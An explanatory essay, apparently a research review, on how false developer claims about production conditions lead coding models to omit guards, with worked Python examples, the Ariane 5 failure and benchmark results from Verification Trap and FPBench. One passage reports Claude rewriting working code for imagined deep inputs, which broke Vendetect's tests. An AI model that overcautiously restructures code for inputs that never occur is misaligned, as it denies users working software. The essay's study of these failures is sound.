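# False user claims about production conditions as a source of unsafe code from language models

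## Production claims, preconditions and safety checks

Programmers get a growing share of their code from language models, systems trained on large bodies of text and code that can write a program in answer to a request in ordinary language. The request says what the program should do. Often it also says something about where the program will run: the numbers never go above 100, the list arrives already sorted, only staff can open the page. A remark of this sort is a *production claim*, a statement of fact in a request about the conditions under which the code will run. (Production is the programmers' word for the live system, with real users and real data, as opposed to the developer's own machine.)

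A production claim is false if it does not hold in actual use. The developer may be mistaken, repeating something that is no longer true, or lying, and the request can read the same in each case. Code that relies on a false claim can return wrong results or lack a check that would have prevented harm. Few experiments change only the production claim in a request, so a good deal of the evidence comes from related kinds of prompt and applies here with some uncertainty.

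### What a coding model can see

In the simplest setup, a model receives one message and nothing else. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on false statements in programming tasks, used this setup. The message was a generic line asking the model to solve the problem, followed by the task. If such a message describes live data, the model can compare the description only with the rest of the message and with what it learned in training.

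Professional developers often use *coding agents*. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines these as systems built on a language model that act on a software environment by inspecting code repositories, running code, and calling tools such as a command shell. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, builds a prompt from separate items, each with a role that sets how much weight it should carry (system first, then developer, user and assistant). Codex places its permissions, any standing instructions, and a short description of the local environment before the user's own message. That description gives the current folder and the type of shell, but has no field for who will call the finished code, how often, or with what data.

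The model then either answers or requests a tool call, for example to read a file. The agent program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. Unlike a model with a single message, an agent can therefore look things up.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing agent, that agent can access the project's files, the terminal, the state of the version history, a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md, and any extensions the user has configured. An agent with that access can often find out where the rest of the program calls a function, or read the code of the web form that feeds it. But a project folder doesn't record how the program is used. Customers' orders are in a production database and traffic figures are in a monitoring system, and the agent can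 reach those only if the developer has connected them or can already reach them from the command line. Even an agent with full access to the logs could see only past requests, not future ones.

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing notes, in every session. A claim about production written there therefore keeps reaching the model after it stops being true, until someone deletes it.

### The discount function

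Suppose a developer who runs a web shop asks for a function that applies a percentage discount to an order, and adds that the percentage is always 0 to 100 because the website checks it. A model could reasonably produce this Python code:

```python
def discounted_total(total, percent):
    return total * (1 - percent / 100)
```

The function correctly returns $60 for an $80 order with a 25% discount. But if someone bypasses the website's form and sends a request straight to the shop's server with a 150% discount, the function computes 80 × (1 − 1.5) and returns −$40. Depending on the rest of the system, the shop may then owe the customer money.

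The function behaves correctly only if it is called with a percentage between 0 and 100. Such a requirement is called a *precondition*. Tony Hoare formalized the idea in 1969 in a logic for reasoning about programs. In that logic, {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. If P does not hold, the statement does not constrain the result.

A *guard* is code that checks a condition at run time and rejects or safely handles the cases that violate it. It is the "safety check" whose absence does the damage in this example, and it takes two lines:

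```python
def discounted_total(total, percent):
    if not 0 <= percent <= 100:
        raise ValueError("percent must be between 0 and 100")
    return total * (1 - percent / 100)
```

This guard rejects a discount of 150%. Another could silently lower it to 100%, which avoids a negative total but makes the order free, so a guard only "handles" the invalid value if the result is safe.

The developer claims both that the website checks the percentage and that the percentage is always between 0 and 100. The first claim may well be true, but it does not guarantee the second, because the form in the customer's browser is not the only way to reach the server. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the client (here the customer's browser) to carry out a protection meant for the server. An attacker can change the values after the check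 has run, or remove the check from the client altogether. MITRE advises repeating on the server any security check that the client performs.

The request reaches the server at a *trust boundary*, the point where data passes from a source the program does not control into code that acts on it. If "the website" had meant the shop's own server code, which checks the percentage after the boundary and is the only caller of the function, the claim could be true. Whether code should rely on such a claim depends on more than whether it is true.

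### Where harm can arise

Let P be the set of inputs that the claim describes, and D the set of inputs that the code receives in production over its lifetime. The claim is true if D is contained in P, and a single input in D that falls outside P makes it false. In the discount example, P is the range from 0 to 100, and the request with 150 is in D but not in P.

If the code is correct everywhere in P, harm can arise only on the inputs in D that lie outside P, written D \ P. (A failure inside P is an ordinary bug that the false claim did not cause.) But inputs in D \ P need not cause harm. Let S be the set of inputs on which the code behaves acceptably, counting a clean rejection as acceptable. The harmful inputs are those in D \ S, which lies within D \ P because S contains P. A function that adds up a list returns the same total in any order, so its S includes unsorted lists, and a false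 claim that the list is sorted causes no harm. In the worst case, S is exactly P and every input in D \ P is harmful, as with the unguarded discount function. The guard enlarges S to cover every percentage, regardless of what the developer said about the website.

The share of inputs that fall outside P is a poor guide to the damage. If one request in a million violates P by accident, the result may be one bad order in a million, but an attacker who discovers the gap can send 150 every time.

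The wording of a claim is also not enough to determine whether it is false. The sentences that He and colleagues inserted into programming problems include an instruction to assume that all input sizes are at most 100. The problem in their printed example already limits the input to a list of 100 passenger records of 15 characters each. D therefore lies inside P, and the supposedly false sentence is true, although it would be false in a problem that allowed 100,000 records.

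### Ariane 5

D can also change while the code stays the same, a problem engineers encountered long before language models wrote code. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, immediately set up an independent inquiry, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the ESA press release that presented the findings.

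The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one number conversion. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and movement, ran practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4. One routine converted the horizontal bias, a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, and the conversion failed.

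The engineers had analysed every operation that could fail in this way, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They did not protect all seven because the computer's workload was capped at 80%, and they judged that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the horizontal bias below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. In the notation above, the assumed range P stayed the same, but Ariane 5's D no longer fitted inside it.

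Nobody caught the change, partly because nobody had written down what to check. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the unit's tests did not include it. The board found that the source code did not refer directly to any justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and it judged that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It recommended reviewing all flight software to identify the implicit assumptions in the code and in its justification documents. The routine that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but the project had kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

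A guard also has to respond safely to the errors it detects. The system detected the failed conversion, but its specification required the processor to shut down on any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup unit can take over. The backup ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. According to the board, the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A web shop can safely refuse an order, but stopping is unsafe in a rocket 30 seconds into flight. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data.

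The parallel with language models is inexact, because several partner organisations approved the Ariane assumption after an analysis, while a coding model may get one sentence from one person.

### Four kinds of claim

If the model accepts a production claim without question, the protection its code is likely to lack depends on what the claim describes. The web shop can provide an example of each kind of claim.

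| Kind of claim | Example | What the code may leave out | A case that breaks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | "The percentage is always 0 to 100" | A range check | A direct request with 150% |
| Data guarantee | "Coupon codes were cleaned upstream" | Safe handling of special characters | A new import route that skips the cleaning |
| Traffic and concurrency | "We only get one order at a time" | A lock on shared records | Two customers redeem the last coupon at the same instant |
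| Exposure | "Only our staff can open this page" | A login or permission check | The shop opens the page to partner companies |

Data guarantees include claims that outside text has been *sanitised* (made harmless before the program uses it). They also include claims that a list is sorted, has no duplicates or is not empty. For two of their three sets of tasks, He and colleagues' main false claim was that a list was sorted. In one of those tasks, the function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The closest pair in a sorted list are always neighbours, so code that relies on the claim can compare only neighbouring numbers. Given the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5, that code finds differences of 4.0 and 3.9 and reports that no pair is close, although 1.0 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart. It does this without crashing or showing an error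 message. A false claim that a list is never empty tends to be easier to notice, because code that computes an average will usually stop with a division by zero.

For claims about traffic and exposure, an input in D has to include the values passed in, whatever else is running at that moment, and who sent the request. For example, a coupon might have one use left. The code reads the remaining count as 1, grants the discount and writes back 0. This works for one customer at a time, but two simultaneous requests can both read 1 before either writes, and both get the discount, even though each request is normal on its own.

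Some real sentences fit more than one row of the table. "Always 0 to 100 because the website checks it" is a range claim that depends on the exposure claim that every request comes through the website, and the exposure claim is the part that is false.

### Claims, requirements and instructions

A request can push a model toward unsafe code without stating any fact about production. For example, "make it faster" is a requirement and "remove the check" is an instruction. A usable test for a claim about production is whether production data could show it to be wrong. A single logged request with 150% would refute "the percentage is always 0 to 100", but no log could refute "make it faster".

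When a model deletes a guard because it was told to, the developer made the decision, but when it omits a guard after reading a claim, it has drawn its own conclusion from information it could not check. Experiments on these two cases therefore measure different things. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), for example, uses usability requirements to attack the safety of generated code, so its results are related but not direct evidence about false production claims.

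Plenty of sentences sit near the borders:

- "All inputs are at most 100. You may rely on this without checking." He and colleagues used a claim of this form, with that second sentence word for word. It is a claim plus a permission, and if a model then omits a check, either half could be the reason. Their sortedness sentence is cleaner, since it says only that "the input sequence is guaranteed to already be sorted in non-decreasing order".
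- "Don't bother validating, the website does that." This is an instruction with a claim as its reason. The instruction still stands if the claim is false, though the developer would probably withdraw it on finding out.
- "Assume the list is sorted." In a textbook exercise this sets the precondition and cannot be false. From a developer who is describing a live system it amounts to a claim about the data.
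- "It only needs to handle percentages from 0 to 100." Strictly this is a requirement about scope. A function that rejects 150 meets it in full.
- "This is just a prototype." It is partly a claim about exposure and partly a hint about how much care the developer wants, and the claim becomes false on the day someone puts the prototype into service.

Even the sentence that He and colleagues added to check whether any extra text would change the results is an instruction by this test. It tells the model to treat the problem statement as the complete specification. They describe it as a true but irrelevant statement. "Irrelevant" is fair given its likely effect, but "statement" is slightly imprecise because the sentence tells the model what to do.

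### Hidden tests, pass rates and the CWE list

In experiments, researchers mostly judge generated code by running it. They use *hidden tests*, which the model does not see, so that neither the model nor any selection step can fit the code to the answers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the hidden tests stay the same whether or not the request contains a false claim, so they serve as D. The usual score is the *first-attempt pass rate* (Pass@1), the share of tasks on which the model's first program passes the hidden tests.

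Such a rate reflects only how the code handles the inputs in the tests. The unguarded discount function would pass hidden tests with discounts of 0, 25 and 100%. It would fail a test with 150%, provided the test's author has decided what the function should do with that input.

A failed test shows that code is wrong but not what sort of security hole it has, if any. Researchers classify these holes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue that contains the entry on client-side checks. Each entry has a name and a number that serves only to identify it. The version of 28 October 2026 has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). *Usability as a Weapon* reports its results by CWE number, so readers can see how often models wrote code open to, say, CWE-78 (an attacker gets the server to run operating-system commands) or CWE-79 (an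 attacker plants a script in a page that other visitors load).

MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances", so code can have a weakness without being vulnerable. The unguarded discount function has the same weakness on a server that only trusted code can reach as on one open to the whole internet. A CWE label describes the code, but the truth of the developer's claim depends on D, so scanning the code alone will generally not reveal whether the claim was false.

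## When code may reasonably rely on a user's claim

Reading the code rarely shows whether a claim about production is true, so whoever writes the code has to decide how far to trust the claim. Relying on it means leaving out a guard or choosing a faster method because the claim makes that look safe. Competent programmers do this all the time. For example, Python's bisect module searches sorted lists without checking that they are sorted. But the same programmers would be alarmed by a payment server that accepted a total calculated in the customer's browser. An account of when reliance is reasonable has to explain why they accept the first case and not the second.

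### The case for deferring to the developer

The argument for deference is roughly that a model should write code for a condition when the developer says it holds, because only the developer knows the system. Code that states its preconditions and leaves callers to meet them is normal engineering, and a check that never fires still takes time and makes the code harder to read.

Developers know things that a model cannot find elsewhere, and some tasks have no single right answer without that knowledge. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which three leading models of the time were asked to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python. All three wrote the obvious one-line version. But C leaves the result undefined if n is already the largest number its type can hold, while Python integers keep growing.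 An exact translation therefore depends on whether the C programmer knew that n never gets that large. A developer can supply that fact by telling the model that "n never exceeds a thousand."

But developers tend to know best the parts they built and what they intended, while a production claim is often about other teams' data, other callers or strangers on the internet. The developer in the discount example described the web form correctly but was wrong about what could reach the server. "My code sorts the list on the line before it calls yours" therefore deserves more trust than "customers only ever use the form", even when the same person says both.

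Design by contract, a method Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s for calls between pieces of software, supports the argument that relying on a stated condition is normal engineering. In this method, the caller is responsible for meeting a routine's precondition, and the routine guarantees nothing if the caller doesn't. Meyer even advised against checking the precondition again inside the routine, because duplicate checks add complexity and blur who is responsible. But data from people or devices outside the program must first pass through separate modules that filter it.

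Both parties to a contract must also be able to read it. The colleague who writes the next caller won't see what a user told a model in a chat unless someone copies it into the code. Design by contract therefore supports relying on a precondition that is written in the code, but gives much less support to relying on an unstated one, as happened with the unprotected variables on Ariane 5.

A check inside a program's busiest loop can slow the program noticeably, and ten lines of checks around one line of arithmetic make the arithmetic hard to see. Needless checks can also mislead, since a reader who finds a guard against negative ages may conclude that negative ages occur in the data. But most guards compare only a number or two, so they add little running time or clutter. A line that tests whether a percentage lies between 0 and 100 also documents that precondition accurately and about as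 briefly as possible.

### When caution breaks working code

A better reason to worry about excessive caution is that it can introduce errors. Trail of Bits describes a developer who suspected that a new open-source tool contained their code. The developer ran Vendetect, which finds code copied between two repositories, but it crashed. They asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. Claude blamed a complex recursive function (one that calls itself), which can exhaust a Python program's memory for nested calls if it goes too deep. Claude then submitted a detailed bug report and an extensive rewrite that replaced the recursion with a loop.

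The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced output and its unit tests failed. Vendetect's author, who reviewed the change, knew that the structure of the inputs kept the recursion shallow, and concluded that Claude "either missed this constraint or wasn't convinced by it". The actual problem was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which Git could not handle on a Mac's default file system. The author restored the original function and later added a clearer error message for that situation.

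So a model can do damage by preparing for inputs that never occur, and a developer who had told it "this never goes more than a few levels deep" would have been right. But the article doesn't report that anyone told Claude about the limit, so the case is weaker evidence about production claims than it first appears. The harm also came from restructuring the function, not from adding a guard. A two-line check that stopped the function at, say, 500 levels would have left its logic alone, and if the check never fired, that would have shown the diagnosis was wrong. I take this more as a reason not to restructure working code for inputs you haven't seen than as a reason to leave out checks.

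### The case for keeping the guard

The opposing argument is that a claim true today may become false while the code is still running, and the model usually cannot verify that it is true even now. If the claim is false, the people harmed may never have seen the request. On this view, the model should write a guard, since doing so usually takes little effort compared with these risks.

Small risks of change add up. If a claim has a 2% chance of becoming false in any given year, the chance that it fails within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Guards can become outdated too. A shop that rejects orders above 50 units because nobody has ever bought more will turn away its first wholesale customer. But that customer will probably complain the same day, while a wrong total can go unnoticed for months. Visible failure is an advantage in a shop, but it wasn't on Ariane 5, where the inertial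 reference systems shut down after detecting an error and the rocket was lost.

A model also cannot verify most of what a request contains, including what the developer wants, and a model that distrusted all of it would write nothing. However, the developer has the authority to decide what the function should do, but not what strangers send to the server. A guard tests the condition on each call, so the model does not have to decide in advance whether the developer's claim is true. This works well for number ranges, but less well for a claim like "only our staff can open this page", where the guard is a permission check and the model may have no way to find out who the staff are.

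A negative total costs the shop money, but a missing permission check may leak the home addresses of customers, who never agreed to trust anyone's claim. The developer who gave the false information is responsible, but that does not protect the addresses. A more serious objection is that a model that overrules its users to protect imagined victims would be a poor tool, and that many programs, such as a script that renames its author's holiday photos, affect no third parties. Adding a guard rarely overrules anyone, however. The developer who asked for a discount function still gets one, and can delete the guard's two lines.

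Both sides can agree that developers are usually right about their production conditions. They disagree about how much harm a wrong claim would do and how much work it takes to prepare for one.

### Two illustrations with numbers

Let p be the chance that the claim is false and causes a loss, L the size of that loss, and C the cost of the guard, all measured over the same period. The guard is worth having if it would prevent the loss and p × L is greater than C. The figures below are invented for illustration.

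Suppose the range check in the discount function takes 2 nanoseconds and the server calls the function 100 million times a day. The check uses 0.2 seconds of processor time a day, or 73 seconds a year, which costs about two cents at $1 per hour. If the user's claim has a 2% chance of proving false during the year, and that would cause a $50,000 loss, the expected loss without the check is $1,000. The chance of a false claim would have to fall below roughly 1 in 2.5 million before the processor time cost more than the expected loss, so the check is worth its processor time even if the 2% estimate is far too high.

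People's time is a larger cost. If writing, testing and reading the guard takes an hour of a programmer's time at $100, the break-even chance rises to 0.2%. The guard is still worth adding in this example, but the expense is a reason not to put checks in every internal function, since 500 guards would cost $50,000, as much as the loss itself.

Binary search code may reasonably rely on a user's claim that a list is sorted, because checking the claim before every search would remove the method's speed advantage. Binary search looks at the middle item of a sorted list, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It needs about 20 comparisons to search a million items, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Checking that the list is sorted means comparing every item with its neighbour, which takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many as the search itself. A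 program that ran this check before every search would do better to look through the whole list from start to finish, which takes at most a million comparisons and works in any order.

Relying on a user's claim that a list is sorted is still dangerous. If the list is actually 3, 1, 2, a binary search for 3 checks the 1 in the middle, continues only to the right, finds 2 and reports that 3 is absent. If these are the numbers of blocked accounts, a blocked customer gains access.

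How much the lost benefit matters depends on how often the program searches. At about one nanosecond per comparison, looking through the whole list takes a millisecond. For a program that searches 100 times a day, relying on the claim saves a tenth of a second a day, and hardly any risk is worth that. For one that searches 10,000 times a second, a full scan each time would keep at least ten processor cores busy. Such a program can still check the list once, when it loads it. A thousand searches then cost about 1.02 million comparisons in total, against up to a billion for scanning, provided that nothing changes the list in between. (A fast path with a slower general method behind it helps only if the program can choose between them cheaply.)

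Relying on a developer's claim about production conditions seems reasonable in two situations. In the first, trusted code that the developer controls establishes the condition just before the call, so a second check adds almost nothing. In the second, checking would take so long that it would defeat the purpose of the code, and a failure would be tolerable. If a check is quick and the data crosses a trust boundary, the developer's assurance is a poor reason to omit the check.

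### Hard cases

Some claims are true when the developer makes them but become false later. For example, the shop might start letting customers combine coupons, so that a 60% coupon and a 50% coupon reach the discount function as 110%. The code would then be unsafe, even though relying on the range claim was arguably reasonable when the code was written. So p has to cover the whole time that the code will be in use, which the developer often doesn't know. A written precondition is also valuable for this reason, because the programmer who adds combined coupons can find it.

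Sometimes an agent finds evidence against the claim. For example, a developer may say that the list of coupon codes is always sorted, while the repository contains a function that adds each new code at the end. The agent then has less reason to defer to the developer's better knowledge, but the repository can also be misleading. The function may be dead code, or another step may sort the list afterwards. Similarly, a test that passes in 150% may exist to confirm that the server rejects that value. An agent can often find out by following the calls. If it can't, it is sensible to point out the conflict and keep the guard in the meantime, because the agent would only be guessing and the developer can probably resolve the question in a minute.

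A third developer says, "I'll run this once on my laptop and then delete it." This is partly a prediction about the developer's own behaviour, and people do keep and share scripts that work. Suppose the script copies customers' names from a spreadsheet into a database. If it pastes each name into the text of a database command, a name that contains database code can change the command. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the name separately as data. The query takes no more effort to write, so the promise to delete the script is no reason to avoid it. A login system and an audit log would take days to build, and the promise is a good reason to leave them out.

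Ordinary evidence helps least with claims about attackers. Suppose the shop's logs show 100 million calls and no percentage above 100. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the rate of such values is below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence, as long as future calls resemble past ones. This is excellent evidence about accidents but nearly worthless against an attacker, who chooses the value on purpose and may not have arrived yet. "Nobody would bother to attack us" is a guess about other people's motives. "Only our own server can call this function" is a better claim because someone can check it by inspecting the network settings and the code.

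### What official guidance asks of models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long description of how their models should behave. Both documents mostly cover general conduct, so applying them to a missing range check takes some interpretation.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the new edition, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These three requirements favour a guard at a trust boundary, where standard professional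 advice is to repeat the browser's checks on the server.

Other passages favour deferring to the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Under this passage, the model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. For the discount function, this clearly supports telling the developer that requests can bypass the web form, but it does not settle whether the first draft should contain the guard.

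The closest thing to a rule about unverifiable context concerns simulations. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task description presents the work as a simulation or an evaluation. The rule covers an agent's actions, and applying it to the code an agent writes is a further step. Still, it also distinguishes claims from instructions, since the model needs an explicit instruction, not just a description of its surroundings, before it can relax its caution.

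OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Many claims about production fit that description, though the entry gives no programming example. In an older edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. A coding model could apply the same test to a user's claim about production by checking which lines would go wrong if the claim were false.

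Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), puts more weight on judgment than on rules. It rejects both "naive instruction-following" and help that hedges everything and refuses when in doubt. Claude is meant to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which supports deference where the developer alone bears the risk, but less so where customers do. The document also counts a model's limited knowledge of its context among the main sources of unsafe behaviour. It favours clear rules most when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. By that reasoning, always checking permissions is easier to defend than always checking whether lists are sorted.

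The most specific advice about unnecessary validation comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. In a guide to writing instructions for AI code assistants, OpenSSF (2025) provides a long sample text for developers to adapt. The foundation warns them not to paste in parts that don't apply, because the assistant may then produce extraneous or even incorrect code to compensate for "attacks that can't happen". It bases its recommendations on expert opinion and the literature, and presents no experiment on this point.

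That warning is about irrelevant instructions, such as rules for database queries in a program that has no database, and a model can often see from the code that they are irrelevant. It does not justify dropping a check because a user says that attacks can't happen. The same sample text includes the instruction to "always validate function arguments", which, taken literally, would add a million comparisons to every binary search. OpenSSF's advice on Rust, a language whose compiler normally rules out many memory errors, is a more useful precedent. OpenSSF suggests telling the assistant to avoid Rust's "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of that responsibility, unless they are absolutely necessary, and to document the justification for each one. Code that relies on a production claim could include a similar justification.

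Models do not reliably follow this guidance. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier edition, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. That score combines many kinds of behaviour, from honesty to the handling of high-risk situations, so a model could achieve it and still accept every false claim about production conditions.

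## Wrong code from false claims about inputs, data and traffic

The most direct measurement of how often a false claim about production leads a model to write wrong code comes from He and colleagues. They added one sentence to existing programming problems and ran the resulting programs on the unchanged hidden tests.

Every problem came in three versions: the original text, one with a harmless extra sentence, and one with a false claim. The version with the harmless sentence was a *control condition*, which separates the effect of a false claim from the effect of adding any text. The function's name and arguments were the same in all three.

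Two of the three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), HumanEval+ and MBPP, consist of short Python functions. For these, the researchers started the problem description with the word "Important", followed by a false claim that the input was already sorted. The third, LiveCodeBench, has newer problems, which often list limits on the input. The researchers added an assumption to the end of this list that no input is larger than 100, with permission to rely on it. They also wrote claims that the inputs were unique, positive or non-empty, but the main results use only the claims about sorting and size.

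Code that relies on a false claim that a list is sorted tends to return a wrong answer, while code that relies on a false claim that the input is small may return the right answer far too late. Comparing every item with every other takes about 10,000 steps for 100 items and 10 billion steps for 100,000. At ten million steps a second, a plausible speed for plain Python, the first job takes a millisecond and the second takes 17 minutes. On the larger input, the program would fail a hidden test with a time limit of a few seconds.

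### First-attempt results

He and colleagues tested five models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They ran all five on HumanEval+ and the Qwen models on the other two benchmarks as well, for a total of eleven model-benchmark pairs.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate, original prompt | Pass rate, false claim | Change in points |
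|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen-7B | 77.95% | 70.38% | −7.57 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen-14B | 84.78% | 68.81% | −15.97 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen-32B | 83.65% | 69.44% | −14.21 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 64.52% | 55.43% | −9.09 |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini | 83.22% | 70.38% | −12.84 |
| MBPP | Qwen-7B | 65.59% | 57.36% | −8.23 |
| MBPP | Qwen-14B | 71.80% | 55.46% | −16.34 |
| MBPP | Qwen-32B | 70.59% | 58.53% | −12.06 |
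| LiveCodeBench | Qwen-7B | 52.14% | 46.97% | −5.17 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen-14B | 66.34% | 57.10% | −9.24 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen-32B | 74.46% | 66.55% | −7.91 |

The first-attempt pass rate fell in every pair, by 5 to 16 percentage points and by about 11 on average. For Qwen-14B on HumanEval+, the share of failed problems rose from 15% to 31%. If the extra sentence had no effect and each pair's rate were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all eleven would fall about once in 2,000 experiments. The pairs aren't independent, because the models worked on the same problems, but chance is still a poor explanation for a drop in every pair.

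It is less certain that the whole drop happened because the sentence was false. He and colleagues don't report first-attempt pass rates for the control condition, so readers can't subtract the effect of adding a harmless sentence. That effect is probably small, since the harmless sentence barely changed the tests that models wrote in another part of the study, but writing tests is a different task. The control sentence also refers to the problem statement "above", although in HumanEval+ and MBPP the added sentence comes first in the description, with little above it except the function's name and arguments.

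The averages may also understate the effect on problems where the claim matters. Some HumanEval functions take a single number, so unless He and colleagues removed them, the claim about sorted input didn't apply to them. Other functions return the same answer whatever the order of their input. On LiveCodeBench, where the drops were smallest, the claim about size was true for at least one problem, the one about 100 passengers, and the researchers don't say how many others it was true for.

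### A program that miscounts even numbers

One of the failures was on problem 110 of HumanEval, in which a function receives two lists of numbers and must decide whether swapping elements between them can make every number in the first list even. A correct program counts the odd numbers in the first list and the even numbers in the second, and returns "YES" if there are at least as many even numbers as odd ones.

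After reading that the input was sorted, a model wrote a program that looks for the first even number in the second list and treats everything after it as even too. This sketch has the same flaw:

```python
def exchange(lst1, lst2):
    odd = sum(n % 2 for n in lst1)
    first_even = next((i for i, n in enumerate(lst2) if n % 2 == 0), len(lst2))
    return "YES" if len(lst2) - first_even >= odd else "NO"
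```

If the first list is 1 and 3 and the second is 2 and 5, the correct answer is "NO", because the first list has two odd numbers and the second has only one even number to exchange for them. The sketch finds the 2, also counts the 5 as even, and returns "YES".

Both of those lists are sorted, so this program is wrong even where the developer's claim is true. Sorting puts numbers in order of size, which doesn't group the even ones together. The claim apparently led the model to write code that relies on an order sorting doesn't guarantee. Strictly, this is an ordinary bug. The drops in the table therefore include both programs that would have worked if the claim had been true and programs that fail either way because the claim misled the model. Running the same code on sorted inputs alone would separate them, but He and colleagues don't report such a run.

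The model also had evidence against the claim. HumanEval's description of the problem includes two worked examples, and the second list in one of them, 1, 5, 3, 4, is not sorted. The sketch still gives the right answer to both examples, so running it on them would not have revealed the error.

A developer's message about a live system usually contains no such counterexample, so a model reading it has less reason to doubt the claim than the models in this experiment had. The effect could therefore be larger in practice. It could also be smaller, because clever shortcuts help more in the short puzzles in these benchmarks than in most business software. He et al. say they did not set out to measure how common false premises are in the real world.

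### Older and smaller models

The five models that He and colleagues tested date from 2023 or 2024 and had none of an agent's tools. By late 2026 professional developers have much stronger models, so the paper's figures are a poor estimate of how often a 2026 frontier model would fail.

The three Qwen models give little evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. The smallest lost the fewest points on all three benchmarks, and the middle one lost the most. With the original HumanEval+ prompts, the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models beat the 7-billion model by about six points. With the false claim, all three scored between 68.8% and 70.4%, and the smallest came out slightly ahead. One possible reason is that better models pay more attention to information in the prompt and are better at turning it into a shortcut. Another is that the smallest model already failed many of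 the affected problems, so it had fewer points to lose. Three models from one family can't settle this, and a frontier model may be more likely to notice that 1, 5, 3, 4 is out of order.

### Do models report a faulty premise?

A pass rate shows whether code is wrong but leaves open whether the model noticed a problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured the noticing. Their benchmark, FPBench, starts from problems in HumanEval and MBPP+ and contains 1,800 faulty ones, 600 for each of three kinds of fault:

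- **Misleading insertions.** The researchers had GPT-4o write comments and hints that contradict what the code does, filtered them by hand, and put them beside the relevant lines.
- **Random deletions.** They removed one piece of information, which could be a variable name, a constant, an operator or a description.
- **Rule-based deletions.** They scored every piece of information by its importance and removed the second most important. Removing the most important one would often wreck the problem so thoroughly that there was nothing left to reason about.

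A piece's importance score is the sum of 0.6 times the rise in the probability of correct code when the piece is present, 0.3 times the information the piece carries about the code, and 0.1 times its joint effects with other pieces. Li and colleagues chose the weights to make the benchmark more sensitive to whether a model identifies errors.

Each of 15 models received the faulty problems twice, once without and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The *proactive error recognition rate* is the share of faulty problems on which the model correctly reported the fault without the instruction. The *passive* rate is the same share with the instruction.

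| Model | All faults, unprompted | All faults, told to check | Insertions, unprompted | Insertions, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% | 29% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% | 16% | 75% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 46% | 16% | 44% |
| Average of all 15 | 28% | 65% | 28% | 61% |

The models could often find a fault when asked to look, but on average they mentioned fewer than a third of the faults unprompted. Training a model to reason at length before answering did not reliably help, since the models with the best and worst unprompted rates, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were both trained this way.

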